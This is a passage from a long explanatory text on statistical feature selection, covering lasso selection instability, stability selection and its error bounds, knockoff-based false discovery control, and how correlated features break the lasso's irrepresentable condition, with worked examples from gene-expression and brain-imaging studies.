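A zero weight from an L1 penalty is weak evidence partly because different features might have received zero weights in another sample of patients. People who hold this view treat the support, the set of features with non-zero weights, as one result of a noisy procedure. Before they believe a feature matters, they want to know how often the procedure would select it again, or how many of the procedure's selections are likely to be false.

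### How often the same genes come back

Schemet, Groll and Friedrich-Welz (2026), in *Selection instability and coefficient uncertainty in Cox modelling after Lasso selection*, measured the problem on NKI70, a dataset with the activity of 70 genes in 144 breast cancer patients, 48 of whom died or developed metastases during the study. They used a Cox model, which computes the same weighted sum as a linear classifier but turns the score s into a rate of events. At any time, a patient's rate is e^s times a baseline rate. With λ chosen by cross-validation, the lasso kept four genes (QSCN6L1, ZNF533, IGFBP5.1 and PRC1).

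Schemet and colleagues then refitted the model on these four genes, used it to simulate 500 new sets of outcomes for the same patients, and ran the lasso on each set with the same λ. Although the simulated outcomes depended only on those four genes, the lasso selected exactly that set in just 3 of the 500 runs (0.6%). On average it selected 5.9 genes. It selected PRC1 in 78.4% of the runs and QSCN6L1 in 48.6%. When cross-validation chose a new λ in every run, the lasso never selected exactly the original set, and it selected 9.2 genes on average. These figures depend on the fitted model, so they warn against reading them as the chances of selection in a new sample of patients.

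Some of the instability probably comes from correlated genes that the lasso can select in place of one another. IGFBP5.1 has a correlation of 0.978 in absolute value with IGFBP5, another measurement in the data. PRC1 has correlations of 0.83 with NUSAP1 and 0.82 with CENPA. In the original fit, the lasso left out IGFBP5, NUSAP1 and CENPA, but it selected all three repeatedly in the simulated data.

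Instability also makes the usual confidence intervals too narrow, because they treat the selected genes as fixed. In simulations with 32 settings, intervals that should have contained the true weight 90% of the time did so only 68% of the time on average. Repeating the selection in every simulated dataset, and widening the intervals accordingly, raised the average to 87%. In the breast cancer data, the interval for IGFBP5.1 widened from (0.12, 0.52) to (−0.09, 0.72), so it no longer excluded zero, but the interval for PRC1 still excluded zero.

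The list can get longer with more patients. In one simulated setting with 50 uncorrelated features, four of them useful, the average number of useless features that the lasso selected rose from 6.4 with 75 patients to 11.1 with 600. Both cases used cross-validation, which measures only prediction error, to set λ.

### Stability selection and its bound

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed keeping only the features that the lasso selects again and again. In one common version, the analyst

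1. draws a random half of the examples;
2. runs the lasso on that half, lowering λ until q features have entered the model, and notes which ones they are;
3. repeats this about 100 times and computes each feature's selection frequency, the share of the halves in which the lasso selected it;
4. keeps the features whose selection frequency is at least a threshold π, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

Under certain assumptions, the expected number of false selections among p features is at most

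q²/((2π − 1)p),

where a false selection is a feature whose weight is zero in the model that generated the data. With p = 1000, q = 30 and π = 0.9, the bound is 900/800, or about 1.1. At a threshold of 0.6 it rises to 4.5.

The bound follows from comparing the lasso's selections from two halves of the data that share no examples. Under the assumptions, a useless feature has at most a q/p = 3% chance of being among the 30 selected from one half. The halves are independent, so its chance of being selected from both is at most 0.03² = 0.0009. If a feature's selection frequency is at least 0.9, the lasso misses it in each half of a random split at most 10% of the time, so it selects the feature from both halves in at least 80% of splits. For a useless feature, the share of splits in which this happens averages at most 0.0009, so the probability that the share reaches 0.8 is at most 0.0009/0.8,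 or about 0.0011. With up to 1000 useless features, the expected number of false selections is therefore at most about 1.1.

The 3% figure requires two assumptions besides independent examples. The lasso must do no worse than random guessing, which is a mild condition. The useless features must also be exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change their chances of selection. This is true if they are independent of one another and of the useful features, but Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that the assumption is stronger than one would wish. In real data, a useless gene that is closely correlated with a useful one is much more likely to be selected than other useless genes.

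The statisticians Rajen Shah and Richard Samworth later proved a bound that doesn't need exchangeability. It covers only features that the lasso rarely selects, meaning with a probability of at most θ from a random half of the data. *Cluster Stability Selection* (Faletto and Bien, 2022) gives the bound as θ/(2π − 1) times the average number of such features that the lasso selects from one half. If θ is 3%, the bound is again at most 1.1 in the example. Unlike the earlier bound, though, it doesn't cover useless features that the lasso selects often.

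Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested the method on 115 samples of a bacterium, predicting its production of vitamin B2 from the activity of 4,088 genes. They left six genes associated with vitamin production unchanged and shuffled the values of all the others among the samples, so any selection of a shuffled gene was certainly false. The lasso with λ chosen by cross-validation selected 14 shuffled genes. Only three of the six unshuffled genes stood out on the lasso's path of solutions, whereas at least four had clearly higher selection frequencies than the shuffled genes. This supports the method, but the test was easier than most real problems because the shuffling also removed any correlation between the shuffled and unshuffled genes.

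### Near-duplicates split the vote

Stability selection can miss the most important signal in the data if several features carry it. Suppose that genes A and B are near-copies of each other and that gene C carries a weaker, separate signal. Small accidents of the sample determine which copy the lasso keeps. In 100 random halves, the result might be as follows:

| | Gene A | Gene B | Gene C | A or B |
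|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 halves | selected | – | selected | selected |
| The other 50 halves | – | selected | selected | selected |
| Selection frequency | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

At any threshold above 50%, the method keeps C and drops both A and B.

Faletto and Bien proved that this happens in a simple model. The outcome is the sum of a hidden variable Z with a weight slightly above 1, an observed feature x₃ with a weight of 1, and noise. The analyst has two measurements of Z, x₁ and x₂, each with a little independent error. As the dataset grows and the errors shrink at a certain rate, the first two features to enter the lasso's path are x₃ and either x₁ or x₂, with about equal probability. The selection frequencies therefore approach ½ for x₁ and x₂ and 1 for x₃, although x₁ or x₂ alone would predict the outcome better than x₃. With ten equally good measurements of Z, each would be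 selected about 10% of the time. In simulations of that case, a model built from the features that stability selection ranked highest usually predicted worse than the plain lasso.

Their remedy is to count selections by cluster. A cluster counts as selected whenever the lasso selects at least one of its members, as in the last column of the table. For prediction, the analyst replaces the cluster with a weighted average of its members, for example with weights proportional to their selection frequencies. Averaging also cancels some of the measurement error. The bound on rarely selected features also applies to rarely selected clusters.

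Counting selections by cluster makes the finding less specific, because a high cluster frequency shows that the lasso relies on some member of the cluster but not which one. For IGFBP5 and IGFBP5.1, data from 144 patients may not support a more specific finding. It is less clear whether PRC1 and NUSAP1, which have a correlation of 0.83, belong in one cluster. The bound doesn't help to decide, because it holds for any division into clusters, including a meaningless one. A cluster containing every gene would have a frequency of 100% as long as the lasso always selected at least one gene.

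### Randomising the penalties or the features

Correlation causes a different problem when a useless feature resembles a combination of useful ones. Suppose that the label depends on x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and standardised, and that x₃ is almost exactly (x₁ + x₂)/√2. Weights of 1 on both useful features have an L1 penalty of 2, whereas a single weight of 1.41 on x₃ gives nearly the same scores with a penalty of 1.41. The lasso can therefore select x₃ in almost every half of the data, and a high threshold won't remove it.

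Meinshausen and Bühlmann's randomised lasso addresses this by randomly setting each feature's penalty strength to λ or λ/α in each run, where α is a number such as 0.5. In the runs that double the penalty strength on x₃ alone, the total penalty for using x₃ is 2.83, so the lasso selects the two useful features instead and the selection frequency of x₃ falls. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that, with enough data and a high enough threshold, the method finds all features with sufficiently large weights and no useless ones, under a weaker condition on the correlations than the ordinary lasso usually needs. In the vitamin data, the randomised lasso selected all six real genes more often than any shuffled gene. However, selections are still split between near-duplicates, because the random penalties favour each copy equally often.

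Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025), in *A Stable Lasso*, object that random penalties may add variability. They first rank the features with a method that takes correlations into account, then multiply the penalty on the feature with rank r by 1 − 1/r. The top feature has no penalty, the second has half the usual penalty and the tenth has 90% of it. The selection becomes more stable because the lasso then tends to choose the same member of a correlated group each time. But whether it chooses the right member depends on the ranking, as Nouraie and colleagues acknowledge. If the ranking puts a useless feature first in every sample, the lasso will select that feature in every sample because it has no penalty.

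Another way to deal with competing copies is to leave some of them out of each selection run. *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates* (Beinrucker, Dogan and Blanchard, 2014) does this by selecting from random subsets of the features as well as of the examples. If each feature has a 12% chance of being in a subset, gene A appears with its copy B in only 12% of the subsets that contain A. Even if the lasso selects B instead of A in half of those cases, it selects A in 94% of the subsets that contain it.

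*Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (Liu and Zheng, 2026) makes the sampling adaptive. Liu and Zheng train many models of any kind on small random subsets of examples and features, called minipatches. A feature's importance is the rise in prediction error when they average only the models trained without it. In the next round, important features enter the minipatches more often, up to a limit of 80%, and the method finally selects features whose sampling probability is above 40%. They prove that this finds exactly the right features if the features are independent and the models are accurate enough. They report the largest advantage over other methods for correlated features, but the evidence there is mainly from experiments. The method predicts numbers rather than classes.

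### Knockoffs and the false discovery rate

An expected number of false selections means little without the length of the list, since one false gene in a list of 50 matters less than one in a list of three. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false selections among all selections, counted as zero if the method selects nothing. Barber and Candès (2014), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, showed how to keep this rate below a chosen target by giving every feature a synthetic competitor, called a knockoff. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, extended the method to classifiers. It has three steps:

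1. Build a knockoff x̃ⱼ for each feature xⱼ without looking at the labels. The knockoffs have the same correlations with one another as the originals, and x̃ⱼ has the same correlation with every other feature as xⱼ does. The correlation between xⱼ and its own knockoff should be as low as these requirements allow.
2. Train a classifier with an L1 penalty on the features and knockoffs together, and compute Wⱼ = |wⱼ| − |w̃ⱼ|, the amount by which a feature's weight exceeds its knockoff's weight in size.
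3. Find the smallest positive t for which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t)/(number of features with W ≥ t) is no larger than the target, and select the features with W ≥ t.

For features that are not normally distributed, swapping any set of them with their knockoffs must leave the whole joint distribution unchanged, not just the correlations. A feature that adds no information about the label is then interchangeable with its knockoff, so its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. About as many useless features therefore lie above t as below −t, and the analyst can use the count of all features below −t to estimate the number of false selections. If 30 features lie above t and two below −t, the estimated share of false selections is (1 + 2)/30, or 10%.

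The added 1 in the numerator makes the guarantee exact, but it also rules out short lists. Even with no feature below −t, the fraction is 1 divided by the length of the list, so at a target of 10% the method selects either at least ten features or none. The lowest target a scoring system with five lines could meet is 20%.

Knockoffs also lose power when features are strongly correlated. For two features with correlation r that the method treats alike, the correlation between each feature and its own knockoff must be at least 2r − 1. This minimum is 0.6 for r = 0.8 and about 0.96 for IGFBP5 and IGFBP5.1. Each gene's knockoff would be almost as useful to the classifier as the gene itself, so W would be small and the method would probably select neither gene. The guarantee allows this because it limits only false selections.

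The original method applies to linear regression with normally distributed noise and more examples than features. Candès and colleagues allow any relation between features and label and any number of features, but the analyst must know the joint distribution of the features. This requirement is most plausibly met in genetics, where many other studies have measured the same variants. In data on Crohn's disease, they made twice as many discoveries as the earlier analysis of the same data.

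### A suppressor counts as a correct discovery

Candès and colleagues count a selection as false if the label is independent of the feature given all the other features. In logistic regression, this means that the feature's true weight is zero, provided that no feature can be predicted perfectly from the others. Their error-rate guarantee therefore concerns the conditional question of whether a feature helps predict the label once all the other features are known.

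In Haufe and colleagues' two-channel example, the suppressor x₂ is informative about the label once x₁ is known, so selecting it is a correct discovery, even though marking it as important violates the statistical association property. A list with a guaranteed FDR of 10% could therefore contain many features that have no marginal association with the label, and a biologist would be wrong to read it as a list of genes that differ between patients and healthy people.

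Candès and colleagues prefer the conditional question because testing each feature separately selects everything correlated with an important feature and misses features that are informative only in combination, such as the two coins in the earlier example. But under their definition, if two features are identical, selecting either is a false discovery, because neither adds information once the other is known. This holds even if together they contain all the information about the label. Adding a tiny independent error to each measurement can make both relevant.

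### Error-controlled brain maps

Knockoffs are partly random, so drawing them again can change which features the method selects from the same data. Analysts can repeat the analysis many times and report how often each feature is selected, but Ramdas (2026) shows in *The stable false discovery rate* that this can undo the error control. Suppose there are ten useful and 90 useless features, and each analysis selects either the ten useful ones or, with a probability of 10%, all 100. The false discovery rate of each analysis is then 9%. In a dataset where 12 of 120 analyses select all 100, each useful feature has a selection frequency of 1 and each useless one has a frequency of 0.1. The frequencies sum to 10 for the useful features and 9 for the useless ones, so the useless features account for 47% of the total.

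The correction divides each analysis's votes by the number of features it selects, so an analysis that selects all 100 gives each a hundredth of a vote. After averaging, Ramdas rescales the scores so that a feature selected every time gets 1. In the example, each useless feature gets about 0.011, and their combined share of the total falls to 9%. In general, useless features' expected share equals the average FDR of the analyses.

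Ramdas used this to make a brain map from scans of 94 people who pressed buttons with the left or right hand. The map covers 67,969 voxels and combines 120 analyses of half the group. The analyses differed in the statistical test and in which participants they included. Each tested every voxel separately and used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to set a cut-off that limits the FDR to 10%. All 120 analyses selected the same 1,786 voxels, another 7,473 were selected by at least one analysis but not all, and the rest were selected by none. In the other half of the group, one analysis of this kind confirmed 58% of the voxels with the highest scores and 4% of those with the lowest non-zero scores.

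The scores therefore help predict which voxels will replicate in new people. The correction made little difference here, because the analyses selected fairly similar numbers of voxels. Since the tests examined each voxel separately, the map shows marginal associations and contains no classifier weights. The error control also depends on an assumption about how the tests of different voxels are related.

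Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Structural Sparsity based Support Identification*, applied stability selection to classifier weights, using brain scans of people with and without autism from several research centres. They trained an L1-penalised logistic regression on random subsets of the scans and voxels, then counted how often it selected each voxel. They sampled voxels in blocks of neighbours, taking the same fraction from each area so that small areas were not left out. They analysed each centre separately and report that the selected regions agreed across centres, while the regions found by testing each voxel separately did not.

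Agreement between centres is better evidence than agreement between halves of one dataset, because different centres have different patients and scanners. As with total variation, though, imposing the same spatial structure everywhere could by itself make the maps more alike. Wang and colleagues set the threshold for displaying voxels by a rule of thumb, so the map has no guaranteed error rate.

### A selection can be stable and misleading

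Critics of this view object that a procedure can make the same mistake every time. Schemet and colleagues acknowledge that their own measures have this limit, since a set of genes that is selected often may still omit relevant genes or include irrelevant ones. Resampling changes which patients are in the data but keeps whatever they have in common. If a hospital scanned its patients on one machine and the healthy volunteers on another, every random half of the data would contain the difference, and voxels that reflect the machine could be selected in nearly 100% of the halves.

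Suppressors are also stable. In the earlier example with eleven electrodes, the best rule subtracts the electrode that records only the heartbeat, so with enough data and a small enough λ the lasso will select that electrode from nearly every half of the data. A researcher who takes its high selection frequency as evidence of a brain signal will become more confident in a false conclusion.

Selections can even become more stable when they depend less on the data. In *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026) fit a separate lasso model for each new case, guided by a more complex model. They then add random noise to the training objective, refit many times and report how often each feature is selected. When they predicted the activity of the gene BRCA1 in breast tumours from 17,322 other genes, a typical model selected 94 genes, but only about 15 of them appeared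 in more than 90% of the refits.

Craig and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a selection probability can change when one training outcome changes by d. If the complex model was not trained on the same data, the limit is proportional to

d/(τ√n),

where τ is the standard deviation of the added noise and n is the effective number of training examples. Doubling the noise halves the limit. With enough noise, the selection would hardly depend on the outcomes at all, which would make it very stable and useless. Craig and colleagues therefore add only as much noise as raises the prediction error by no more than 5%.

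Defenders can reply that they use stability to reject features rather than to prove that the remaining ones matter. QSCN6L1 was selected in fewer than half of the simulated datasets, even though it affected the outcomes in all of them, so its appearance in one list of four genes is weak evidence that it is related to survival. But a low selection frequency is also weak evidence against a feature with close substitutes, because near-duplicates can divide the selections between them.

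Selection frequencies are irrelevant to what a particular model responds to. If a hospital used the four-gene model, an error in measuring QSCN6L1 would change a patient's score, even if the lasso would rarely select that gene again.

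## Whether selection finds the right features when features are correlated

All four views accept that a sparse rule responds to the features on its list. They disagree about whether the list also names the right features, and correlation is the main reason why it may not. To study this, statisticians usually assume that the data come from a sparse linear model,

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ + noise,

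in which most of the true weights βⱼ are zero. The right features, or relevant features, are those with non-zero true weights. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true weights and can count the mistakes.

This definition concerns the conditional question, so a suppressor counts as relevant, while a drug that works only by lowering blood pressure counts as irrelevant once the model includes blood pressure. If a study doesn't measure a cause of the disease, features that merely correlate with that cause can have non-zero true weights. If two features are identical, the true weights are not unique. A method can therefore select exactly the right features by this definition without identifying any causes.

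### The irrepresentable condition

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, asked when the lasso finds the relevant features given enough data. Their criterion, sign consistency, is met if the probability that every estimated weight matches the true weight in sign (positive, negative or zero) approaches 1 as the number of examples grows.

Whether the lasso meets this criterion depends almost entirely on one condition. Take an irrelevant feature k and find the weights that best predict it from the relevant features. Flip the sign of each of these weights if the relevant feature's true weight is negative, then add them up. The sum must lie between −1 and 1 for every irrelevant feature. In symbols,

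|C_kS · C_SS⁻¹ · sign(β_S)| < 1,

where S is the set of relevant features, C_SS is the matrix of correlations among them, C_kS is the row of correlations between feature k and each of them, and sign(β_S) lists the signs of their true weights. Zhao and Yu call this the irrepresentable condition, because the relevant features must not represent an irrelevant one too well.

For a fixed number of features, Zhao and Yu proved that the lasso is sign consistent if all the sums stay within these limits by some fixed margin. If any sum lies outside the limits, the lasso is not sign consistent, even if the analyst could pick the best λ for each dataset in hindsight. When the number of features grows with the number of examples, the condition is still sufficient under further assumptions, but they could not show that it is necessary. *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026) still describes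 the condition as sufficient and essentially necessary.

These results are for predicting numbers. *Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection* (Fan, Ke and Wang, 2016) gives a version for other losses, which replaces the correlations with second derivatives of the loss. In logistic regression, this weights each example in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is its true probability of being positive. An example at 50% counts about five times as much as one at 95%, so correlations between features matter mainly among the uncertain examples.

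### Three features are enough to break it

Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be standardised features, where x₁ and x₂ are relevant and uncorrelated, and x₃ is irrelevant but has correlation r with each of them. The best prediction of x₃ from the other two is r·x₁ + r·x₂. If both true weights are positive, the sum is 2r, so the condition requires r < 0.5. At r = 0.6 the sum is 1.2 and the condition fails.

To see what goes wrong, suppose that the true weights are 2 and 3 and that the data are unlimited. With half the average squared error as the loss, a lasso that used only the relevant features would give them weights of 2 − λ and 3 − λ. The prediction errors would then still contain λx₁ + λx₂, which has a covariance of 1.2λ with x₃. But a weight can stay at zero only if this covariance is at most λ, so x₃ enters the model however small λ is. For λ below 1.4, the solution is

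(2 − 1.43λ, 3 − 1.43λ, 0.71λ).

At λ = 0.1 the weights are 1.86, 2.86 and 0.07. At λ = 1 they are 0.57, 1.57 and 0.71, so the third feature, which is irrelevant, has a larger weight than the first, which is relevant.

The lasso makes this mistake because x₃ can substitute for the two relevant features with a smaller penalty, as in the earlier example with the randomised lasso. If the true weights are −2 and 3, the substitution no longer works, even though the correlations are the same. Shrinkage then leaves a term of −λx₁ + λx₂ in the errors, and this term's covariance with x₃ is −0.6λ + 0.6λ = 0.

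Zhao and Yu simulated both cases with 1,000 examples and r = 2/3. When the true weights were 2 and 3, the lasso selected x₃ first and never dropped it, but when they were −2 and 3, the lasso removed x₃ at a suitable λ.

People who prefer patterns to weights could reply that x₃ is not a wrong feature. In the example with r = 0.6 and positive weights, its covariance with the target is 0.6 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 3, the same as x₂'s, so a pattern would rightly give both features equal values. Selecting x₃ is a mistake only for the conditional question.

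### Weak correlations add up

With more relevant features, much smaller correlations can violate the condition. In *Model Selection for High-Dimensional Regression under the Generalized Irrepresentability Condition*, Javanmard and Montanari (2013) consider an irrelevant feature whose correlation with each of *s* mutually uncorrelated relevant features is *a*, where the relevant features all have positive true weights. With enough data, the lasso wrongly selects the irrelevant feature once *a* exceeds 1/*s*, which is only 0.1 for ten relevant features.

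Zhao and Yu also checked how often random correlation matrices satisfy the condition:

| Number of features | One in eight relevant | One in four relevant | Half relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 72.7% | 33.8% |
| 32 | 83.1% | 22.3% | 1.3% |
| 128 | 43.0% | under 1% | 0% |
| 256 | 19.5% | 0% | 0% |

Real correlations are not random, and some regular patterns are harmless. The condition holds if the features can be ordered so that the correlation between two of them falls by a constant factor with each step between them. It also holds if all pairs of features have the same positive correlation, however high, though the margin can be tiny. With ten relevant features, a common correlation of 0.95 and all true weights positive, the sum is 0.995, just below the limit of 1.

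A tiny margin is of little use in a finite dataset. Fan, Ke and Wang simulated this arrangement with 100 examples and 200 features, ten of them relevant, and raised the common correlation from 0 to 0.95. They concluded that the lasso's path is very unlikely to contain the exact set when features are highly correlated. Zhao and Yu also found that the margin matters, using 100 simulated feature matrices, each with 100 examples and 32 features, five of them relevant. Some λ gave the right signs in nearly every run when the largest sum was below 0.8, but in hardly any run when it was above 1.3.

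### What survives when the condition fails

Meinshausen and Yu (2009), in *Lasso-Type Recovery of Sparse Representations for High-Dimensional Data*, showed that the failure is often mild. They replace the irrepresentable condition with a weaker one, which roughly says that no small set of features comes too close to being linearly dependent. In the most favourable case, the sum of the squared errors in the weights is then, with high probability, at most a constant times

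σ² × s × log(p)/n,

where σ² is the noise variance, s the number of relevant features, p the number of all features and n the number of examples. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 features raises this bound by only two thirds, while doubling the number of examples halves it. If the bound is small, the lasso selects every feature with a large true weight. It may add irrelevant features, but not too many, and their weights are small.

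The weights of 1.86, 2.86 and 0.07 fit this description, and dropping all weights below 0.5 leaves the right two features. Javanmard and Montanari instead refit the model without a penalty, using only the features that the lasso selected, and then keep the s largest weights, where s is the number of relevant features and the analyst has to know it. In the example, refitting on unlimited data gives weights of exactly 2, 3 and 0. With ten relevant features, their method tolerates correlations of nearly 0.32 with the irrelevant feature instead of 0.1.

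The adaptive lasso is another option. *Adaptive Proximal Causal Inference with Some Invalid Proxies* (2025) uses it to detect invalid proxy variables, because correlations among the proxies can break the condition the ordinary lasso needs, even if fewer than half of the proxies are invalid. However, Javanmard and Montanari note that the adaptive lasso's guarantee covers only the case where the number of features stays fixed while the number of examples grows.

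All of these remedies weaken as the features approach linear dependence. If r rises from 0.6 to 0.7 in the three-feature example, the solution for small λ becomes

(2 − 15λ, 3 − 15λ, 20λ).

At λ = 0.1 the weights are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.0. The irrelevant feature now has the largest weight, and dropping small weights would remove x₁ first. A test of accuracy would hardly reveal this mistake, because the average squared difference between these predictions and the best possible ones is only 0.1, less than 1% of the variance that the relevant features explain.

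### False selections among independent features

The lasso can select wrong features even when the features are independent. Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015), in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, simulated 1,010 examples with 1,000 independent features. Only 200 of the features were relevant, each with a true weight of 4, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. The signal was so strong that ranking the features by their unpenalised weights put all 200 relevant ones first. As the penalty was reduced, the lasso selected its first irrelevant feature after an average of only 32 relevant ones. By the time it selected the last relevant feature, an average of 15% of the selected features were irrelevant.

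Su and colleagues attribute the lasso's selection of irrelevant features to shrinkage. The lasso makes the selected weights too small, so part of each selected feature's effect stays in the residuals. With many relevant features, these unexplained effects add up to what they call shrinkage noise, and some irrelevant features happen to correlate with it.

The irrepresentable condition gives a rough check on the 15%. Even independent features have small correlations in any sample, typically about 0.03 in size with 1,010 examples, and each irrelevant feature has one with each of the 200 relevant features. Across the 800 irrelevant features, the sum in the condition then has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it falls outside the limits for roughly 35 of them. If a list contains all 200 relevant features and 15% of its entries are irrelevant, it also has about 35 irrelevant features.

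The problem is smaller when fewer features are relevant. With 250 examples, 1,000 features and 18 strong relevant ones, an average of 13.4% of the selected features were irrelevant when the last relevant one entered. Without noise in the data, the average was 1.7%, and the lasso selected exactly the relevant features in 75% of the runs. Su and colleagues proved that best subset selection can avoid these errors if the signals are strong enough, but it is too slow for problems of this size. They add that logistic regression with an L1 penalty also has shrinkage noise.

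In studies with few examples, chance correlations are far larger. Fan and Lv consider 50 examples and 1,000 independent features, where a feature typically has a correlation of about 0.45 with at least one other, and a combination of several others can correlate with it even more strongly. Selection can therefore pick a gene that has no link to a disease outside the sample instead of one that does.

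### How common methods compare

Kumar, Bhattacharyya and Bouchard (2021) ran the largest comparison of methods, in *Numerical Characterization of Support Recovery in Sparse Regression with Correlated Design*. They simulated problems with 500 features and 80 different correlation structures, varying the noise, the number of relevant features and the number of examples. They combined five penalties or procedures with five ways of choosing λ, for a total of more than 28 million fits.

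Correlation had little effect on how many irrelevant features a method selected. That depended mainly on the method itself. The elastic net selected the most, the lasso fewer, and penalties that level off, such as SCAD, fewer still. Correlation instead caused methods to miss relevant features. The share of missed features stayed low until the problem reached a certain difficulty and then rose quickly, at about the same point for every method. Kumar and colleagues measure difficulty by

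α = (smallest non-zero true weight)² × ρ/(noise variance),

where a smaller α means a harder problem. The quantity ρ is close to zero if other features can almost replace some of the relevant ones. They found α more useful than the irrepresentable condition, which was related to the lasso's accuracy only to the extent that it was related to α. This doesn't contradict Zhao and Yu, whose theorems describe what happens as the data grow without limit.

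How the analyst chose λ mattered about as much as the penalty. Kumar and colleagues scored each combination of the two by how far its selections fell short of the best set that any method produced at any λ, so 0 is a perfect score. With plenty of data, little noise and few relevant features, the lasso scored 35.2 with cross-validation and 4.6 with an empirical Bayes criterion, which penalizes each additional feature. SCAD scored 0.8 with BIC, which also penalizes each additional feature. The lasso with cross-validation, which many applied papers use, was among the worst combinations in the study.

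The study also found limits to Meinshausen and Yu's reassuring result. When correlations were weak, wrongly selected features usually had small weights. But in problems with many relevant features, strong correlations, and either high noise or few examples, the average weight of the wrongly selected features could be five to ten times the average true weight. Real problems can be harder still, because every simulated dataset had at least twice as many examples as features, while gene and brain-imaging studies usually have far fewer examples than features.

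### Whether structured penalties relax the condition

Adding an L2 penalty changes the condition, for better or worse. Suppose the relevant features are uncorrelated. Let A be the sum in the lasso's condition for an irrelevant feature, and M that feature's covariance with the target. A short calculation like the one for three features shows that the elastic net leaves the feature out if

|A + λ₂M/λ₁|/(1 + λ₂) < 1,

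as long as λ₁ is small enough to keep all the relevant features. The elastic net thus replaces A with a weighted average of A and M/λ₁. This helps if the irrelevant feature has almost no marginal link to the target, perhaps because its correlations with different relevant features cancel out. In the example with r = 0.6 and true weights of 2 and 3, M is 3 and the elastic net makes matters worse. At λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1, the left-hand side rises from 1.2 to 3.6. With true weights of −2 and 3, the lasso was safe, but an elastic net with λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 1 selects x₃.

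*2D Stability Selection* (Nouraie, Zhu and Muller, 2026) reports a simulation with 100 examples and 1,000 features, five of them relevant. Ten irrelevant features were correlated with the relevant ones so that the sum in the lasso's condition was 1.153. In random halves of the data, the lasso selected these ten 47% of the time on average, compared with 56% for the four weaker relevant features, so selection frequency alone barely separated the two groups.

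Nouraie and colleagues then added random noise to every feature before each fit. On average, noise with a standard deviation of δ has the same effect as an L2 penalty with λ₂ = δ². At δ = 0.5, the lasso selected the ten irrelevant features only 9% of the time. With much more noise, it dropped the relevant features too. An elastic net without added noise also excluded the irrelevant features, so the noise probably helped by acting as an L2 penalty. Nouraie and colleagues warn that adding noise can make selection worse on other data.

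Total variation (TV) has a similar weakness, because its success depends on the shape of the true weights. It is meant to find the edges between blocks, and the direction of neighbouring edges matters, much as the signs did for the lasso. Suppose an analyst uses TV to remove noise from a row of measurements whose true values are (0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2). Any sequence that rises from 0 to 2 without falling has a TV of 2, so extra upward steps within the middle level don't raise the penalty, and noise can produce them. If the true values are (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0), an extra dip or bump in the middle block does raise the penalty. TV therefore finds isolated blocks more reliably than staircases. If the relevant voxels are scattered, its main assumption, that the weights form blocks, is wrong.

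The elastic net's assumption can also be wrong, as in Breheny's example of two genetic variants, only one of which does damage. Kumar and colleagues still suggest the elastic net to analysts who mainly want to avoid missing relevant features.

Fan, Ke and Wang instead assume that a few common factors cause most of the correlation, as general movements of the economy do among economic indicators. They estimate these factors, subtract their effects from the features, and run the lasso on what remains, with the factors as additional unpenalised features. This works well when the assumption is true, but it does not help when an irrelevant feature is a combination of two relevant ones.

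### Large groups get small weights

Even if a method selects all the right features, correlation can distort their ranking. Toloşi and Lengauer (2011), in *Classification with correlated features*, found in simulations that a feature's weight falls as the number of features correlated with it grows.

Suppose a model with an L2 penalty has m identical standardised features with a combined true weight of c, and no other feature correlates with them. With half the average squared error as the loss and unlimited data, each gets a weight of c/(m + λ₂). If λ₂ = 0.5, a single gene with a true weight of 1 gets 0.67, while each gene in a group of ten copies with a combined true weight of 2 gets 0.19. A reader who looks only at the top of a list ranked by weight sees the weaker signal and may miss the stronger one.

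Adding up the weights within each group solves most of this problem. The group's total is 1.9, or 95% of its true value, but the single gene's weight is only 67% of its true value. The L2 penalty therefore favours large groups when the analyst ranks groups, even though it favours small groups when the analyst ranks individual features.

### What would settle the matter for one dataset

An analyst cannot check the irrepresentable condition directly, because it depends on which features are relevant. The analyst can instead assume that the selected set is correct and compute the sum for every other feature. If any sum lies outside the limits, the lasso could not reliably have found this set even if it were correct. A wrong set can also pass this check, as in Zhao and Yu's example with r = 2/3, where a large λ selects only the irrelevant x₃. That set passes because x₁ and x₂ each have a correlation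 of only 0.67 with x₃.

Zhao and Yu also give a check that doesn't require knowing which features are relevant. The condition holds if there are at most q relevant features and all correlations are below 1/(2q − 1) by some margin. But for five relevant features the limit is 0.11, which few real datasets would meet. Kumar and colleagues suggest estimating α from the data instead, as a rough sign of whether correlation and noise have made selection unreliable.

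Simulating labels for the real feature matrix is more informative because it keeps the actual correlations. Schemet and colleagues did this with the breast cancer data, treating the four selected genes as the true features. An analyst can also simulate outcomes from rival sets, for example by replacing PRC1 with the strongly correlated NUSAP1. If both versions produce nearly the same selections, the original list is not evidence for one gene over the other. The simulation still assumes that a sparse linear model is true and that its noise level is realistic.

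If the method is at fault, another method or more data of the same kind may be enough. In the example with r = 0.6, an unpenalised fit finds the right weights given enough examples. How many it needs depends on how much each feature varies independently of the others. If we consider only the two genes in each pair, estimating the separate weights of PRC1 and NUSAP1 takes about three times as many patients as estimating those of uncorrelated genes with the same precision. For the near-duplicates IGFBP5 and IGFBP5.1, it takes about 23 times as many. Researchers would need far fewer cases if they found patients in whom the two measurements differ, or changed one gene's activity in a laboratory while holding the other fixed.

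## How often features unrelated to the label receive large weights

Researchers agree that suppressors can mislead a reader who treats heavily weighted features as markers for the label, but they disagree about how often real classifiers give suppressors large weights.

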